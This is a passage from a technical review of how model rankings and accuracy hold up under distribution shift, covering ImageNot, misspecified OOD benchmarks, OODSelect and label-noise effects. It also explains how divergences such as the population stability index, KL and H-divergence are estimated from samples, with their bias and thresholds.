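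The derivation assumes that Δ is unrelated to θ. If the data shift along a direction that the classifier relies on, as when a shortcut stops working, θ·Δ can be large, and it differs between classifiers depending on how much they rely on the shortcut. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down completely if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. The setting is also too simple to reproduce the CIFAR-10 line, which is shifted down by 0.45, while the theorem predicts a line through zero. The derivation does show how a line can arise, and that the order of the classifiers can change only if Δ is related to θ.

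### The same order on a very different dataset

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and much of his research is about why they have driven progress despite their flaws. One answer is that models keep their ranking on other data even though their accuracy does not carry over. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) argue that a good benchmark should above all provide robust rankings, even if accuracy falls when the data change.

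Salaudeen and Hardt tested this with a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it, while keeping its size of 1,000 classes and 1,000 training pictures per class. The pictures came from LAION-5B, which has more than five billion captioned images from the web. They removed every class that overlapped with ImageNet and chose pictures by how closely their captions matched a dictionary definition of the class. Nobody checked the labels, so many of them are wrong. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

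They then trained nine milestone ImageNet network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones, from scratch on the new data. To avoid tuning until the expected order appeared, they fixed the number of tuning runs per design in advance and widened the search for every design if any of them failed to train. The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, about 40% for AlexNet and 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When each design's accuracy relative to AlexNet was compared across the two datasets, the nine points fitted a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

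The ImageNot experiment is strong evidence about model designs but weaker evidence about deployment. Freiesleben and Zezulka find a similar pattern in other work on ImageNet, where accuracy drops sharply but rankings stay stable. In ImageNot, each design was trained and tested on the same distribution. A clinic that buys a finished model does not retrain it on its own patients, so the model keeps any shortcut it learned from the original training data. The experiment can therefore help a developer choose which design to train on new data, but it does not show whether the better of two trained models stays better after a shift. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to other uses of benchmarks.

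### Shifts that scatter the models

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, models with about 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. This spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it but did not remove it.

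Part of this spread may arise because the test patches all come from ten slides and so are not independent. When Miller and colleagues replaced varied CIFAR-10 pictures with near-copies, the spread widened considerably more when they changed the test set than when they changed the training set.

Another exception arose when the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which lowered R² to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the pictures, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² was 0.93. Their theory predicts this, because the line holds if the shift rescales the spread of the data equally in all directions.

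On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line relating ID to OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch. Two models with the same ID accuracy can therefore differ in accuracy after deployment because one has also learned from more varied images. A buyer who compares only ID accuracy would not see this difference.

In their pneumonia experiment, Zech and colleagues trained five models on different mixes of hospitals. The models' ranking by AUC on held-out patients was the exact reverse of their ranking in Indiana. Each model had its own held-out set, so the held-out scores don't come from a single shared test. But a developer who picked the training mix with the highest held-out score would have picked the worst of the five for Indiana.

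*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines the same kind of shift, in which an example's source predicts its label and the strength of that link changes. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy, but the strength of the shift predicted it well. Five runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the ID and OOD accuracies.

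### Do the usual tests leave out harmful shortcuts?

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rising line, where models with higher held-out accuracy also do better after a shift, shows a defect in the tests. The line looks like evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, because models that exploit such shortcuts should score higher on held-out data and lower after a shift. Salaudeen is also the first author of the ImageNot paper, so the disagreement is not between separate camps.

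Their argument starts from how much a shortcut must change before it reverses the order of the models. Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally common classes apart and can use two independent features. Let a feature's strength be the distance from each class's average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations. The stable feature has a strength of 1 in both training and deployment. The shortcut has a strength of 1 in training and s in deployment. A model that uses only the stable feature has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%, in both settings. A model that adds the two features has an accuracy of Φ((1 + s)/√2) in deployment.

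| Strength s of the second feature in deployment | Accuracy with the stable feature only | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

If the second feature weakens only to 0.8, the model that uses it loses accuracy but is still better than the other, so choosing by held-out accuracy gives the right model. The order reverses only when the feature loses more than about 59% of its strength. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states this condition more generally. A test can show whether models avoid a misleading feature if, in the out-of-distribution data, the feature's link with the label reverses or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

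Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call an OOD test set misspecified if it does not meet such a condition. They examined two widely used collections, WILDS and DomainBed, and found the rising line in most of the datasets. On these datasets, ordinary training often gives the highest OOD accuracy, ahead of methods designed to ignore shortcuts. If the tests contain no harmful change in a shortcut, that result is weak evidence about how useful those methods are. The researchers recommend building tests from events that break old associations, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against averaging results over datasets, because the average can hide datasets in which the order of the models changes.

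Their reasoning establishes what a test of robustness to shortcuts must contain, but not how often those conditions occur in deployment. A test set in which a feature keeps 80% of its strength is useless for studying harmful shortcuts, but it may accurately represent the data most deployed models receive. The lack of a linear trend across models also can't be the only evidence that a test set is good, since a tiny or badly labelled test set could scatter the models' scores too.

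### Searching for examples where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts inside the usual OOD test sets. Their method, OODSelect, starts with 710 to 4,200 models trained on the same ID data and records which models are right on each OOD example. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. The researchers measured the final correlation only on models they had set aside.

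The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3, meaning that higher in-distribution accuracy tended to go with lower accuracy on that subset.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments: toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
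| VLCS: objects in photos | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita: animals at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS: objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. Both can be true because accuracy on the whole set is an average. If one model is 1 point better than another overall and 0.5 points worse on the 77%, it must be about 6 points better on the remaining 23%.

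Several checks suggest that the subsets reflect something the models have in common. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not simply collecting hard cases. When the researchers chose the subset with one family of networks and measured the correlation with another, the effect varied in strength but persisted. Healthy X-rays made up 39% of the chest X-ray subset and 38% of the whole set, so that label alone does not explain the reversal. The subset did contain more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, and models that did better overall did worse on those patients.

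The result has other limits. The researchers searched for a reversal, as the simulated analyst of Dwork and colleagues searched for lucky variables. Testing on fresh models protects against a pattern that belongs only to the first set of models. But the researchers chose and tested on the same examples, so the experiment does not show that a fresh sample of patients would contain a similar 77% subset. Weaker models also need not do better on all 55,000 X-rays. They could do much better on a minority, which would set the direction for the whole subset, and no better or worse on the rest. The correlation of −0.60 gives the direction and tightness of the trend, not the number of points a clinic would lose by choosing the higher-scoring model.

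Wrong labels could produce part of the pattern, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often than a weak one does. But for models that link pictures to text and had no training on these tasks, the correlation on the selected subsets was positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better of these models should have done worse on the subsets too. The result fits the view that the reversal comes from what the other models learned from their ID data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this result as evidence that models that link pictures to text are immune to shortcuts, because the ID and OOD pictures may both have been new to them, or may both have appeared in their original training.

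### Wrong labels can reverse the order

The misspecification argument concerns the test data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In one experiment, networks had to say whether a handwritten digit was below five. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer in training and did so less in the OOD test. They mislabelled some of the training pictures and trained each network until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. When many were wrong, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

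A second experiment used satellite images from FMoW, selected so that the region of the world partly predicted the label. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, some on labels corrupted with 50% probability.

| Training labels | Did the network fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Positive |
| Half corrupted | Yes | Negative |
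| Half corrupted | No | Positive, but weaker |

The researchers attribute this to how a network memorises wrong labels. The real content of the picture matches a different label, so the network has to use irrelevant details to reproduce the wrong one. Using these details does little harm on data from the same distribution, but a shift can change them. Shortcuts make matters worse, because a network that relies on an easy feature treats more of the picture as irrelevant.

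Their theorem shows how the harm adds up in linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k irrelevant features, and its score on a correctly classified example is at most 2. The shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least 22% on the shifted versions of such an example when k is 50, and at least 98.9% when k is 100. The average shifts all lower the score, so their effects add up, while the random variation partly cancels out.

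In their simulations with a linear classifier, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because a bigger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. However, a corruption rate of 50% is extreme, and the researchers built the shortcuts into both image datasets. The experiments show that the reversal can happen under conditions that occur in milder form in practice, but not how often it does. The trend stayed positive for networks that stopped short of memorising the wrong labels, so developers can check whether their own networks have memorised them.

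### What would settle the disagreement

Hardly anyone disputes the measurements. Miller and colleagues report the Camelyon17 results themselves, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reproduce the rising line on complete test sets. One dispute is about how common harmful shortcuts are in deployment. Miller and colleagues describe a regular pattern across about 60 shifts, which favours the view that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. But researchers assembled those shifts from public datasets and artificial changes to pictures, which are not a sample of the places where people use models.

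A sample of real deployments, chosen before anyone knew the results, would be better evidence. For each deployment, researchers would need a range of models trained on the same data, the models' held-out scores, and labels for a few thousand deployment examples. They could then measure how often the held-out ranking fails in deployment. Such data are scarce because a hospital normally tests only the product it has bought. Wong and colleagues' comparison of Epic's two sepsis models is a small exception. The version with the higher reported AUC also did better in use, although local adjustment may explain part of its lead.

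Such a study should include models with similar held-out accuracy. The choice between AlexNet and a network from ten years later is clear without one, but a clinic comparing products may find that their held-out accuracies differ by only a point or two. On shifts like Camelyon17, a difference that small would hardly help the clinic choose.

The other dispute is whether average OOD accuracy is the right outcome to measure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe an opposing view, that a correlation which still helps on the OOD data as a whole is not a harmful shortcut. They reply that an association such as the one between occupation and gender can hold in both training and deployment, so that using it raises average accuracy while the model fails the people who don't fit it. Suppose one model is right for 92% of patients without a rare condition and 60% of patients with it, and another is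 right for 90% and 75%. If 5% of patients have the condition, the first model has the higher average accuracy, 90.4% against 89.3%. Both the held-out test and the average in deployment would favour the first model, but it would be the wrong choice for a clinic whose main worry is missing the rare condition.

Researchers cannot settle which outcome matters by collecting more data, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is. They can use data to test whether models keep their held-out ranking within the groups that matter, if they name those groups beforehand. Searching afterwards, as OODSelect does, is a good way to find groups where the ranking may fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how common such groups are.

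*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes a further measurement for language models that would help developers choose between models with the same ID accuracy. Models that are better on their own domain tend to be better on every other one, so scores on any two OOD test sets will seem to agree. The method therefore removes the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy predicts and correlates what is left. A strong correlation would mean that a model that beats its predicted accuracy on one shift tends to do so on others, so a developer could learn something about an unseen deployment by testing on any convenient shift. If the correlation is weak, beating the prediction on one shift would be little evidence that the model will beat it on another.

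## How can the distance between training and deployment data be measured from finite samples?

Developers often have plenty of inputs from deployment long before anyone has labelled them. A hospital can export last month's X-rays immediately, for example, but confirming the diagnoses may take months. Developers can compare these unlabelled inputs with the training inputs by estimating a divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. However, an estimate from samples can be far from the true divergence, and even the true divergence may have little to do with how much accuracy drops.

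Without deployment labels, developers can compare how common each input is under P and Q, but not how often each label is correct for that input. All these divergences are therefore zero under a pure concept shift.

### Five divergences

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If inputs fall into categories, with shares pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, then

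TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where Σ adds over all categories. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs. In the clinic example, 80% of the patients in the training data are older, against 30% at the clinic, so the total variation is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The logarithm measures how strongly one example from category i favours P over Q as its source, and the KL divergence is the average of this measure over examples drawn from P. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) connects KL divergence to hypothesis testing. When the number of examples n is large, the best test's chance of mistaking data from Q for data from P falls roughly as exp(−n × KL). For the clinic, KL(P‖Q) is 0.53, so each additional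 patient multiplies that chance by about 0.59.

The KL divergence is infinite if some category occurs under P but never under Q. It also depends on the order of the distributions, since KL(Q‖P) for the clinic is 0.58. Adding the two directions gives the population stability index, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is 1.12 for the clinic. Banks use this index to check whether their customers have changed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is also symmetric, averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends it for extreme cases because it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69.

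The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E‖x − z‖

The minimum is over all ways of pairing inputs x from P with inputs z from Q. The Wasserstein distance has the same unit as the data. If a new monitor raises every blood pressure reading by 5 mmHg, the distance is 5 mmHg, however widely the readings are spread.

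Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a similarity function s, which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from P, and z and z′ from Q,

MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(z, z′)] − 2 × E[s(x, z)]

This is how much more alike two inputs are when they come from the same distribution than when they come from different ones.

The H-divergence depends on a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Each classifier h answers 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, and

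d(P, Q) = 2 × max |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|

where the maximum is over all h in H. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed that you can calculate it for two samples by finding the classifier in H that best tells them apart. If that classifier mistakes a share a of the training inputs for deployment inputs, and a share b of the deployment inputs for training inputs, the H-divergence is 2 × (1 − a − b). It is 0 if the classifier can do no better than guess and 2 if it separates the samples perfectly.

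The H-divergence depends heavily on the choice of H. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) explain that it is always zero if H contains only the two classifiers that give every input the same answer, and twice the total variation if H contains every possible classifier. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) show a case in between, where a linear classifier cannot separate two samples but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the same data have very different H-divergences depending on which type of classifier H contains.

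The next table gives each measure for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages one unit apart.

| Measure | Possible values | Value for the two normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | 0.50 |
| Population stability index | 0 to infinity | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 to infinity | 1.00 |
| MMD, with s = exp(−(x − z)² / 2) | 0 to 1.41 | 0.42 |
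| H-divergence, with a single cut-off as classifier | 0 to 2 | 0.77 |

### A bound on accuracy after the shift

Ben-David and colleagues used a version of the H-divergence to limit how badly a model can do on Q. For any model h in the class H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ × D(P, Q) + λ

λ is again the combined risk, the total error on P and Q of the best joint model. D is the H-divergence computed over a larger set of classifiers, each of which outputs 1 wherever two particular models from H disagree.

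The proof has three steps. Let h* be the model whose errors on P and Q add up to λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The error of h on Q is therefore at most the error of h* on Q plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on Q.
2. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement on Q is at most ½ × D higher than on P.
3. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on P is at most the error of h on P plus the error of h* on P.

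Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Ben-David and colleagues first proved a simpler bound with total variation. They noted that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts differences that don't affect any model in H. Using D instead avoids both problems if H is simple enough, and the developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs.

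### Why the bound is too loose to predict a drop

The clinic's model is wrong for 10% of patients in the training distribution and 22.5% at the clinic. If two models in H disagree on exactly the older patients, D is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the bound on the model's error at the clinic is 10% + 50% + λ, which is at least 60%. The bound is this high because it covers the worst case, a model that is always right for one age group and always wrong for the other. The clinic's model is only 25 points less accurate for younger patients, so the same shift raises its error by 12.5 points, a quarter of the 50 points in the bound.

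The bound becomes useless if a classifier can easily tell the two data sources apart. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognize the hospital system misclassified only 0.05% of the NIH images and 0.02% of the Mount Sinai images, so the H-divergence for networks of that kind is about 2 × (1 − 0.0005 − 0.0002), or 1.999. The bound includes half of that, 0.999, so it allows almost any error rate at the other hospital. Yet the pneumonia model trained at NIH lost only 0.055 in AUC at Mount Sinai. Many differences between two hospitals' images need not affect the diagnosis.

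Accuracy can drop sharply even when the divergence is zero, because λ can be large. Zhao and colleagues built an example in which the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. The deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A model that answers 1 only between −½ and 1½ is always right on both. If a network's early layers add 1 to the training inputs and subtract 1 from the deployment inputs, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every divergence between them is zero. But the right answer is now 1 above ½ in training and 1 below ½ in deployment, so a model that is always right in training is always wrong in deployment, and λ in the bound has risen from 0 to 1.

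Developers often measure divergence on a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs, and this example shows what that approach can miss. They also cannot calculate λ without deployment labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labels to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model trained on other data.

Their own experiment used a simplified version of the bound that left out λ and the allowance for sampling error. They trained models to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, and estimated the distance between two product types by training a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. Models trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound was worse than the error rate of guessing. The experiment supports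 using the distance to rank a few sources of training data, at least when the same words mark a good review of any product.

### Two samples from one distribution look different

All of this assumes that developers know the divergence between P and Q, but they have only samples. Suppose that P and Q are the same distribution, with 20 equally likely categories, and that a developer draws 200 examples from each. The expected count in each category is 10, but the actual counts are typically off by about 3. These errors differ between the two samples, so the samples look different even though they come from the same distribution. The average total variation between them is about 0.17, the average KL divergence is about 0.095, and the average population stability index is about 0.19. These are plug-in estimates, which treat the observed shares as the true ones.

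The last figure matters most in practice because fixed thresholds are common. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.1 and 0.25 as the usual thresholds in credit scoring. A bank comparing two samples of 200 customers would, on average, detect a change even when there was none.

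A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ be the observed shares of category i in samples of n and m examples. When both are close to the true share pᵢ, the logarithm of their ratio is approximately (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ) / pᵢ. The index is then approximately

Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ

The difference p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ has an average of zero, so the average of its square is its variance, which is pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) × (1/n + 1/m). Dividing by pᵢ leaves (1 − pᵢ) × (1/n + 1/m). The values of 1 − pᵢ over k categories add up to k − 1, because the shares add up to 1. The average index is therefore approximately

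(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With k = 20 and n = m = 200, this is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19. The approximation doesn't require equally likely categories, as long as each contains a reasonable number of examples. It gives half as much for the KL divergence and an eighth as much for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For total variation with equally likely categories, the average is about √((k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m) / (2π)).

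| Examples in each sample | Total variation | KL divergence | Population stability index | Index that 5% of identical pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.095 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.0095 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| 20,000 | 0.017 | 0.00095 | 0.0019 | 0.0030 |

With 100 times as much data, the index and the KL divergence shrink by a factor of 100, but total variation shrinks only by a factor of 10, because it depends on the size of the errors in the shares, not their squares.

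The result depends mostly on the size of the smaller sample. A bank that compares a million past customers with 200 new ones should expect an index of about 0.095 even if nothing has changed.

### Upward bias and scatter

Test accuracy is unbiased, but a plug-in divergence is biased upward. It cannot be negative, so every error in a category's share, high or low, pushes it up. In the example with two samples of 200, the index varies between pairs of samples with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 19) × 0.01, or 0.06. Averaging the index over a thousand such pairs would remove nearly all of this scatter, but the average would still be about 0.19 instead of the true value of zero. A bank that plots the index each month, with a few hundred customers in each sample, could therefore see a steady apparent shift for years. Pooling the months into one large sample would reduce the bias.

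Fixed alarm thresholds don't account for either effect. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that banks use them without reference to error rates, although a high index can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo later showed that, when nothing has changed, the index for k categories and samples of size n and m, divided by 1/n + 1/m, follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal variables. With 20 categories and two samples of 200, about 95% of sample pairs drawn from the same distribution exceed a threshold of 0.1, and about one in six exceeds 0.25. To keep false alarms at 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.30, or keep it at 0.1 and collect about 600 examples for each sample.

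With large samples, the alarm lines can miss real shifts. Suppose half of the 20 categories grow from 5% to 6% of the customers and the other half shrink to 4%. The index is 0.04, which is less than half of the usual alarm line. But with 20,000 examples in each sample, it is 13 times the level that the index would exceed by chance 5% of the time if nothing had shifted. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) describes the same pattern, with too many calls to rebuild a model when samples are small and too few when they are large. It proposes a statistic whose limits depend on the sample size, the number of categories and the size of shift a bank is willing to tolerate. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, also derive chi-square limits for the KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences.

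Empty categories cause a separate problem, because the index is infinite when a category is empty in one of the two samples. This happens in about one pair of samples in 700 in this example, so the true average of the plug-in index is infinite, and the figure of 0.19 applies only to the other pairs. Zhao and Lai (2020) make the same point in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* about the plug-in KL estimate, whose bias and variance are infinite at any sample size. One remedy they describe is to add a small amount to the numerator and denominator of each ratio, which creates a new bias but reduces the total. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite without any adjustment.

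### Many dimensions

The rule for the index also shows why the problem gets worse with more variables. Ten variables with ten ranges each make 10 billion combinations. Almost every example then has a combination to itself, and the total variation between two samples is close to 1, whatever distributions they came from. If the developer leaves continuous variables ungrouped, no two examples match and the total variation is exactly 1.

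Classifier-based estimates have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 points with 1,000 variables each are drawn from one continuous distribution and split at random into 500 "training" and 500 "deployment" points. A linear classifier has one weight per variable, so requiring a score of +1 for every training point and −1 for every deployment point gives 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns. These have a solution unless the points are linearly dependent, which has probability zero. The classifier therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the H-divergence between the samples is 2, the maximum, although the true value is 0. On new points the same classifier would be right half the time. Even with 2,000 points, a perfect linear separation exists for about half of such splits.

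The Wasserstein distance can be estimated without dividing the data into categories, but in d dimensions the error shrinks only about as fast as n to the power −1/d, where n is the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and 10³⁰ times as many in 100. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) warn in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* that, because of such poor estimates, judging image generators by their estimated Wasserstein distance systematically favours those that make blurry pictures.

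The Wasserstein distance between two samples can be large even when they come from the same distribution, because random points in many dimensions are far apart. If each of 1,000 independent variables has a standard normal distribution, two random points are about 45 units apart. The Wasserstein distance between a training sample and a deployment sample of 500 points each is then more than 40, although the true distance is zero. If every deployment point moves by one unit along one variable, the true distance rises from 0 to 1, but the distance between the samples changes by only about 0.01 on average.

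Estimates of the KL divergence also converge slowly in high dimensions. Zhao and Lai analysed an estimator that compares each training point's distance to its nearest neighbours in the training sample with its distance to those in the deployment sample. If the deployment neighbours are much further away, deployment data are rare in that region. For distributions within a bounded region, their upper bound on the estimator's bias shrinks as (ln N / N) to the power 1/d, where N is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of dimensions. In 10 dimensions, going from a thousand examples to a million cuts this bound by a little under half. They also proved that no estimator can do much better, and that none works uniformly well for all continuous distributions.

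The sampling error of MMD doesn't grow in this way with the number of dimensions. But when all points are far apart, a generic similarity function gives nearly the same value for every pair, so real differences between the distributions hardly change the result. Gulrajani and colleagues cite work showing that a test based on MMD loses its ability to detect differences as the dimension rises. They also argue that any divergence that is easy to estimate has to miss some differences. If a divergence can always be estimated accurately from m examples, it can hardly distinguish a distribution from a fixed list of m² examples drawn from it, because a sample of m from the list would look like a sample from the distribution itself.

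### How much data the bound needs

Ben-David and colleagues proved that the H-divergence between samples approaches the true one as the samples grow. With samples of size m from each distribution, the true value exceeds the measured one by at most

4 × √((V × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the VC dimension of the class H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is the number of variables plus one.

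Their review data had 1,600 variables, the counts of the most frequent words and word pairs, so V is 1,601. Each product type had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 6,000 and δ = 5%, the numerator is 1,601 × 9.39 + 3.69, or about 15,041. Dividing by 6,000 gives 2.51, and four times the square root of that is 6.3. The H-divergence cannot exceed 2, so this guarantee gives no information about its size. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 47 million reviews of each product type.

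The term is even larger in the bound on the model's error, about 9.0 with the same data, because the classifiers that detect disagreement between two models are more complex than the models themselves. Ben-David and colleagues wrote that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and they dropped the term from their calculations.

The bound requires the best possible classifier, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. An ordinary training procedure finds a slightly worse one, so it underestimates the divergence between the samples, while the bound requires an overestimate. In *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019), Schoenauer Sebag, Schoenauer and colleagues add that the version of the divergence in the bound is not suited to estimation at all, which is why Ben-David and colleagues used the simpler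 H-divergence in their experiment.

The formula's bound holds for every distribution and every classifier in H, so the actual error of an estimate is usually much smaller. Developers need to measure that error directly on their own data.

### Telling a shift from noise

The simplest correction is to remove the bias. For the population stability index, developers can subtract (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), so that the index averages about zero when the two distributions are identical. For MMD, the bias comes from comparing each example with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. If two random inputs have an average similarity of 0.4, samples of 200 give an average MMD² of 2 × (1 − 0.4) / 200, or 0.006, when the true value is zero. Leaving out the self-comparisons makes the estimate unbiased. Corrected estimates are sometimes negative, even though a distance can't be, because they must average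 zero when the true distance is zero. The scatter remains, and the index in the example still varies by about 0.06 from one pair of samples to the next.

For classifiers, the remedy is to test on held-out data, as it is for accuracy. In the example with 1,000 points, a classifier trained on 500 of them would be right on about 50% of the other 500, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A result of 52% would not be evidence of a shift, but 60% would be strong evidence. A result near 50% does not prove that the distributions are the same, because the classifier may be too simple or may have had too few examples to learn the difference.

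A permutation test can show whether a measured divergence is larger than chance would produce, and it works for any divergence. The developer mixes the two datasets, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the divergence between the groups. Repeating this a thousand times shows what values to expect when both groups come from the same distribution. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the one between the original datasets, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An index of 0.19 from two samples of 200 in 20 categories would not be evidence of a difference, because almost half of the shuffles would exceed it. Zhao and Cao (2023), in *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, use such a test to give each measure the same false alarm rate before comparing how many real differences each one detects.

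The shuffle assumes that the examples are independent. If each sample's 2,000 records come from 400 patients with five identical records each, the average index between two such samples is 0.095, compared with 0.019 for independent records, because the repeated records add no information. The developer has to keep each patient's records together when shuffling, since shuffling single records would make ordinary variation between patients look like a shift.

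It also helps to measure the distance between two datasets known to share a distribution, because this shows how much of a measured distance could be sampling noise. Gulrajani and colleagues did this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and covariances of features that a network extracts from two sets of pictures. They scored a generator that had memorised its training pictures. The distance between those pictures and the held-out test pictures was 5.63, although both were samples from the same distribution. A real image generator scored 38.6, so most of its distance was not sampling noise.

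The baseline can also change the conclusion. In the same study, a neural network trained to tell two sets of pictures apart gave the memorised pictures a divergence of 14.7 and the generator 12.9. The network had overfitted the limited set of memorised pictures. Gulrajani and colleagues wanted the memorised pictures to have the higher divergence because they aimed to penalise memorisation, but a developer trying to detect a shift would consider that result a false alarm.

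None of these checks can show that a shift matters. With enough data, every real difference is statistically significant, even a slight increase in scanner brightness that doesn't affect the diagnosis. A useful baseline is the distance between two past months in which the model's accuracy held steady. It is better than the distance between two random halves of one month because it includes the harmless changes that occur all the time.

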